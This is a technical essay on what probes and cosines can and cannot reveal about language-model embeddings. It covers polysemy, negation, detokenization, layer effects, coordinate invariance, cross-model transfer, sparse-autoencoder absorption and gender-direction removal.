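GPT-J has one row for " bank", which it learned from texts about both lenders and rivers. Suppose the financial uses contributed nine times as much to the row as the river uses, and the two contributions are perpendicular. The row's deviation from the mean then has a cosine of 0.99 with the financial direction and 0.11 with the river direction. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, 0.11 is about seven standard deviations above chance, so an accurate river direction would still pick out " bank". A probe can therefore detect several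 senses in one row, but it cannot determine which sense applies in "the boat drifted towards the bank", because the row is the same as in a sentence about loans.

Negation fails for a different reason. Suppose a researcher scores a phrase by adding up its tokens' positions s along a valence direction. For "not good" to come out negative and "not bad" positive, the scores would have to satisfy

s(" not") + s(" good") < 0 < s(" not") + s(" bad")

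If a phrase's score is the sum of its token scores, " not bad" can score higher than " not good" only if " bad" scores higher than " good", but the direction is meant to rank them the other way. The score for " not" doesn't help because it adds the same constant to both phrases. A non-linear classifier that takes both vectors as input could learn the rule, but the classifier would then be combining the words, which the embedding space doesn't do.

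Even that classifier can fail on irony. "Great work" can be praise after a success or sarcasm after a failure, but its two tokens have the same embeddings in both cases, so telling the two readings apart requires the surrounding text.

Hidden states reflect the surrounding text, but their cosines also need careful interpretation. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosines between BERT's hidden states with human judgements. Cosine understated the similarity of frequent words, both to other occurrences of the same word and to different words, even after the researchers controlled for multiple senses. A low cosine between two occurrences of " bank" is therefore weak evidence that they have different senses. It is better to compare that cosine with the cosine between two occurrences known to share a sense.

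### Words without a row

A tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". A probe on the embedding matrix can then score only the fragments. The model has to combine the fragments in its layers, which researchers call detokenization.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, worked mainly with Llama2-7B. They split single-token words into fragments, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the last fragment's hidden state at each layer with every row of the input embedding matrix. By layer 15, the best match was the whole word's row for more than 80% of the words, and for 93.2% it was the best match in at least one layer. When they introduced typos instead, the best match was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

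This test doesn't work for words that have no row. For those, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the word's last fragment into a prompt for repeating a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B repeated the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state led the model to repeat the word correctly. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent these as whole words. The prompt may also fail for some words the model does represent this way, since an answer counted as correct only if the model produced every fragment.

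The combined states can serve as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues added such vectors for multi-token words without retraining the model, and its predictions on Wikipedia text did not get worse. A researcher could score the same vectors with a probe trained on ordinary embedding rows. The scores would need checking against human labels, because vectors taken from hidden states may be distributed differently from the rows the probe was trained on.

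Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined how the fragments combine. They measured success by the cosine between the last fragment's hidden state and the intact word's hidden state at layer 30 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. They then paired splits that succeed with splits that fail:

- "po" + "or" succeeds (0.91) and "err" + "or" fails (0.48). The two share their last fragment, so only information from the first can explain the difference.
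- "fo" + "lder" succeeds (0.94) and "fo" + "od" fails (0.51). The two share their first fragment, so the difference has to come from the last.

For each pair, they copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. When the pair shared the last fragment, copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. When the pair shared the first fragment, copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the output of the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

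The same division of labour appeared in twelve models, spread over one to five layers in some and five to ten in others, depending on how the model encodes word position. It is less clear whether the feed-forward network looks the word up in a stored list, as Kaplan and colleagues propose. Busigin and Pinter argue that it does not, because scaling the network's output from zero to its normal strength raised the cosine smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence, because scaling a looked-up vector could also produce a smooth change.

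How Llama2-7B treats a split word can depend on where the split falls. After " ad" + "vanced", it predicts much the same next words as after " advanced". After " advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter tested only words that also exist as single tokens, because they needed an intact version for comparison. Their results may not carry over to words that have no single token, such as "unhappiness".

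Some of this process can be studied without running the model. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examines it using only the model's weights. This still requires more than the embedding matrix, because the weights that combine fragments are in the layers.

### What later layers add and lose

Later layers add context, but some information becomes harder to extract. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, trained non-linear probes on BERT, whose layer 0 is the word embedding, to predict part of speech and Hewitt and Liang's random tags.

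| BERT layer | Part of speech | Random tag for each word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 77% |
| 1 | 84% | 80% |
| 4 | 88% | 80% |
| 8 | 88% | 75% |
| 12 | 85% | 68% |

Each figure comes from a probe restricted to the fewest dimensions that kept it within five points of the best score, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is informative. Part of speech becomes easier to read as layers add context, while word identity, which the random tags measure, becomes harder to read after layer 4. The embedding already holds most of the part-of-speech information in four dimensions, the number the layer 0 probe needed.

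Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found a similar pattern across 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1. They trained probes at each layer to predict a word's lemma and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Linear probes identified the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy declined in later layers, for example from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every depth in most languages.

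The lemma probes barely beat probes trained on random labels, so they mostly recognised words they had seen in training. The inflection probes beat their controls by 0.4 to 0.6, which is stronger evidence of a general pattern. Inflection may be easy to probe partly because Li and Subramani used the last fragment of a split word, where English usually puts its inflections.

The same cosine can also mean different things at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, half of the variance in the hidden states was in 373 principal components at the first layer, 240 at the middle layer and 35 at the last. In Pythia-6.9B, the numbers were 391, 1 and 96. Because one component accounts for at least half of the variance in Pythia's middle layer, it can dominate any cosine there, even if it is unrelated to the property under study.

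Comparisons between layers can also confound depth with position. Hiraoka and Inui probed the embedding of the token they wanted to spell, but in later layers they probed the position just before the next letter. To predict the "k" of "token", for example, they used the hidden state after the model had read "t o". The rise in accuracy partway through the network therefore doesn't show how much spelling information a layer adds at the token itself. The model is also about to output the letter at the position they probed, so the last layers should encode it well whatever the embedding contained.

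No single layer is best for every property. A word's identity is easiest to read in early layers, but context helps in reading its part of speech. Tikhomirova and Wulff found frequency easier to read in early layers and affect in later ones. A low probe score on the embedding matrix therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a property, and even when the score is high, it may be higher at a later layer.

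### Predictions do not fix the angles

Cosines between output vectors can change while every prediction stays the same. In an invented example, a model has four tokens, each with a two-coordinate output vector, and its final hidden state is (2, 1). Multiplying the first coordinate of every output vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of the hidden state by 3 leaves each token's dot product with the hidden state unchanged.

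| Token | Output vector | Score | Changed output vector | Score with hidden state (2/3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " dog" | (1, 1) | 3 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| " cat" | (1, −1) | 1 | (3, −1) | 1 |
| " desk" | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−3, 1) | −1 |
| " lamp" | (−1, −1) | −3 | (−3, −1) | −3 |

The scores are identical, so both models assign the same probabilities. But the cosine with " dog" goes from 0 to 0.8 for " cat" and from 0 to −0.8 for " desk". Subtracting the mean changes nothing, because the four vectors already average to zero.

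This change is possible in GPT-J. Just before computing its output scores, the model multiplies each coordinate of the final hidden state by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Dividing one factor and its offset by 3, and multiplying the matching coordinate of every output vector by 3, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

Any invertible matrix can likewise be applied to the hidden states without changing the model's predictions, provided a matching matrix transforms the output vectors. *All or None* (Marconato, Weichwald and colleagues, 2024) considers models that meet a diversity condition, which requires that the final hidden states span the whole space and that the differences between output vectors do too. If one model meets this condition, any other model with the same number of dimensions and the same predictions differs from it only by such a matrix and a constant vector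 added to all output vectors.

A matrix of this kind preserves parallel lines and the scores of linear probes, so these properties are reliable. For example, if " dogs" minus " dog" is parallel to " cats" minus " cat" in one model, it is parallel in the other. Lengths and angles are unreliable because they can differ between the two models.

If the differences between a model's output vectors don't span its hidden space, even linear properties may differ between models that make the same predictions. For example, a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of only 26 letters would have output differences spanning at most 25 dimensions. Its hidden states could vary freely in the other 4,071 without affecting a prediction, and a probe might find a property there that a model with the same predictions lacks. GPT-J has 50,257 output vectors, which is more than enough to span its hidden space.

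The theorem also assumes that the two models make identical predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that two trained models with a limited number of dimensions need not exactly match the true distribution of text, or each other. They also note that researchers often see parallel differences where the theorem doesn't guarantee them, and suggest that the architecture or training procedure favours some of the equivalent models over others.

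Regularization, the penalty on large weights during training, is one influence on that choice. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied matrix factorization, a simple linear method that learns vectors for users and items in recommender systems. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices, any rescaling of the coordinates is an equally good solution. In one version of the full-size model, the cosine between any two different items was exactly 0, though the model's predictions were unchanged.

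If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not change cosines. Language models are often trained with weight decay, which penalizes each matrix separately, so the cosines between their embeddings are probably not completely arbitrary. Steck and colleagues still expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, because different layers may have different penalties, but they did not prove this. They also leave open whether even the unique solution gives the best measure of similarity.

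One response is to choose a measure that gives the same answer in every equivalent model. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Their causal inner product rests on the assumption that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular. For two directions u and v in the output space, they use

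⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. In the example, C is the identity matrix before the change and has 9 and 1 on its diagonal afterwards. The product for " dog" and " cat" is 1 − 1 = 0 before and 9/9 − 1 = 0 afterwards. The same cancellation works for every invertible matrix, because C changes along with the vectors.

This inner product makes measurements independent of the choice of coordinates, but it doesn't ensure that they reflect meaning. Dividing by the covariance is equivalent to whitening the embeddings, and whitening made Kozlowski and colleagues' Gemma 3 axes worse at predicting human ratings.

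Training may also make ordinary cosines work better than the algebra suggests. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) accept that the training objective leaves the ordinary dot product undetermined. But they show, in a simplified model where yes-or-no concepts determine the next token, that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used for training, can still make independent concepts nearly perpendicular. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2. The proofs cover simplified parts of training, for instance with the context vectors held fixed, so they explain why independent concepts tend to be nearly perpendicular but don't guarantee the angles in any given model.

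All of these results concern output vectors, while GPT-J's token embeddings are input vectors. GPT-J's layers normalize each hidden state, dividing it by a measure of its size, before using it. Stretching one coordinate of the input vectors would change that measure by different amounts for different tokens, and adjusting the weights of later layers could not in general undo the effect. In a tied model, the same matrix serves both sides, so changing the output vectors also changes the input vectors. Cosines between input vectors therefore have a somewhat firmer basis, though this doesn't show that they measure similarity of meaning.

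### Moving a direction to another model

Coordinate 7 of one model's embeddings has no particular relation to coordinate 7 of another's, and the two models may not have the same number of coordinates, so copying a probe's weights from one to the other would give meaningless results. Relations between tokens can still be compared across models, because the comparison doesn't require matching coordinates.

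*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* took the same 20,000 tokens in several models of one family and computed the cosine for every pair, about 200 million pairs per model. It then correlated one model's cosines with another's. The correlations were high between GPT-2 models of different sizes and between the output matrices of Llama 3 models.

That is more agreement than identical predictions would require, since models that make the same predictions can have quite different cosines. It fits the suggestion that training favours particular geometries. Shared training text probably also contributes, though the paper could only assume that models in a family had largely the same data.

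The exceptions include Llama 3 models with separate input and output matrices, which had high correlations in their output matrices but low ones in their input matrices. Gemma 2 models also had low correlations, although they tie their weights. A finding about GPT-J's input embeddings may therefore not appear as similar cosines in another model.

Small neighbourhoods were more widely similar across models. The paper approximated each token as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights between models. The weights were similar for most tokens, including in Llama 3's input matrices. So two models may place " dog" similarly relative to its neighbours but arrange distant parts of the vocabulary differently.

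If a linear map A takes one model's vectors to another's, it can also take a direction in the first model to a direction in the second. The paper fitted such a map on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens and used it to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. The smallest model has 2,048 dimensions and the largest has 4,096, so a linear map from the smallest can reach a subspace with at most half of the largest model's dimensions.

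When the embeddings are transformed by a matrix A, a probe's weights need a different transformation from a steering vector. In the four-token example, A multiplies the first coordinate by 3, so the steering vector (1, 0) becomes (3, 0). But a probe with weights (1, 1), which scores " dog" 2 and " cat" 0, needs weights (1/3, 1) to give the same scores after the transformation. Multiplying its weights by A instead gives (3, 1), which scores " dog" 10 and " cat" 8.

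If labelled tokens are available, training a new probe on the second model is simpler than aligning the two embedding spaces. Models in the same family often share a tokenizer, so the same labels and held-out tokens can be reused. Comparing the two probes' scores on individual tokens then shows whether they agree.

### Properties without labels

A probe finds only the property that its labels describe. MW and JB found 26 letter directions in GPT-J because they labelled tokens by letter, and the same vectors may vary along other directions that nobody has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find such directions without labels. They are small networks that re-express a vector a as a combination of a few features from a large set:

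f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f, called a latent, is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training makes the reconstruction â close to a and penalises active latents, so only a few of the thousands available are non-zero for any vector.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether these features match a property with known labels. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts about the first letters of words and took the hidden states at the word's position. They compared a linear probe for each letter with the latent whose direction was most similar to the probe's. None of the autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had released with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, matched the linear probes' average F1 score.

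At layer 3, one latent looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on "snake", "soggy" and "steam" but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, compared with 0.52 for the main S latent, but it was about five times as active. It therefore added about as much of the S direction (5 × 0.12 = 0.60) as the main latent usually does.

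Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They confirmed it by switching off the "short" latent, which greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. When they removed the S component from the latent first, switching the latent off had no significant effect.

The penalty on active latents probably causes absorption. Representing "short" with both an S latent and a "short" latent takes two active latents, but one is enough if the "short" latent includes the S direction. The problem was worse in autoencoders that were larger or allowed fewer active latents, so adding latents doesn't solve it. A latent can also split, for example into one for words that begin with "L" and one for words that begin with "l", but this is easier to notice than a detector with arbitrary exceptions.

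The comparison favours the linear probe in some ways, since it was trained on the correct labels and the autoencoders received none. Chanin and colleagues report only an 80/20 split of the tokens, so variants such as " short" and "SHORT" may have fallen on both sides, which would make the probe's score somewhat too high. Neither point explains why an S latent would skip a common S word, and the ablation shows that the model's answer depended on the missing part.

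Sparse autoencoders are still useful for suggesting properties that no one has labelled. A researcher can inspect a latent's most active tokens, propose a label, apply it to the whole vocabulary and train a probe on it. Training an autoencoder directly on the embedding matrix would be harder than training one on hidden states, because there is less data. GPT-J's matrix has only 50,257 rows, about three per latent for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, whereas more hidden states can be collected by running the model on more text.

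### The gender direction

Removing a direction can hide a property from the researcher's test while leaving it in the vectors. In the best-known example, from 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues derived a gender direction in word2vec from pairs such as "she" and "he". Words for some occupations lay towards one end, in line with stereotypes. To correct this, the researchers removed the gender component from words that ought to be neutral. Hernandez and Andreas cite the work as an early case of a linear subspace that encodes a meaningful attribute.

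In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the gender information remained. Words that had leaned strongly towards one gender before the removal still clustered together afterwards, and a classifier could still tell the two groups apart. The original test could not have detected this because it measured bias along the direction the method had removed, so any word would score zero, whatever its neighbours were.

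Words can remain grouped by gender stereotype after the gender direction is removed. Suppose, for illustration, that words with a female stereotype average (0.6, 0.2) and words with a male stereotype average (−0.6, −0.2), where the first coordinate is the gender direction. The second coordinate might reflect texts about care work, in which the first group occurs more often. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves averages of 0.2 and −0.2 on the second. If individual words vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold at zero still sorts about 98% of them correctly.

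Whether this counts as a failure depends on the application. If an application uses only the words' positions along the "she" and "he" direction, the removal works. An application that compares whole vectors, such as a search for similar words, can still reproduce the stereotype through the remaining coordinates. Later linear erasure methods are more thorough, but they remove only information that a linear classifier can use.
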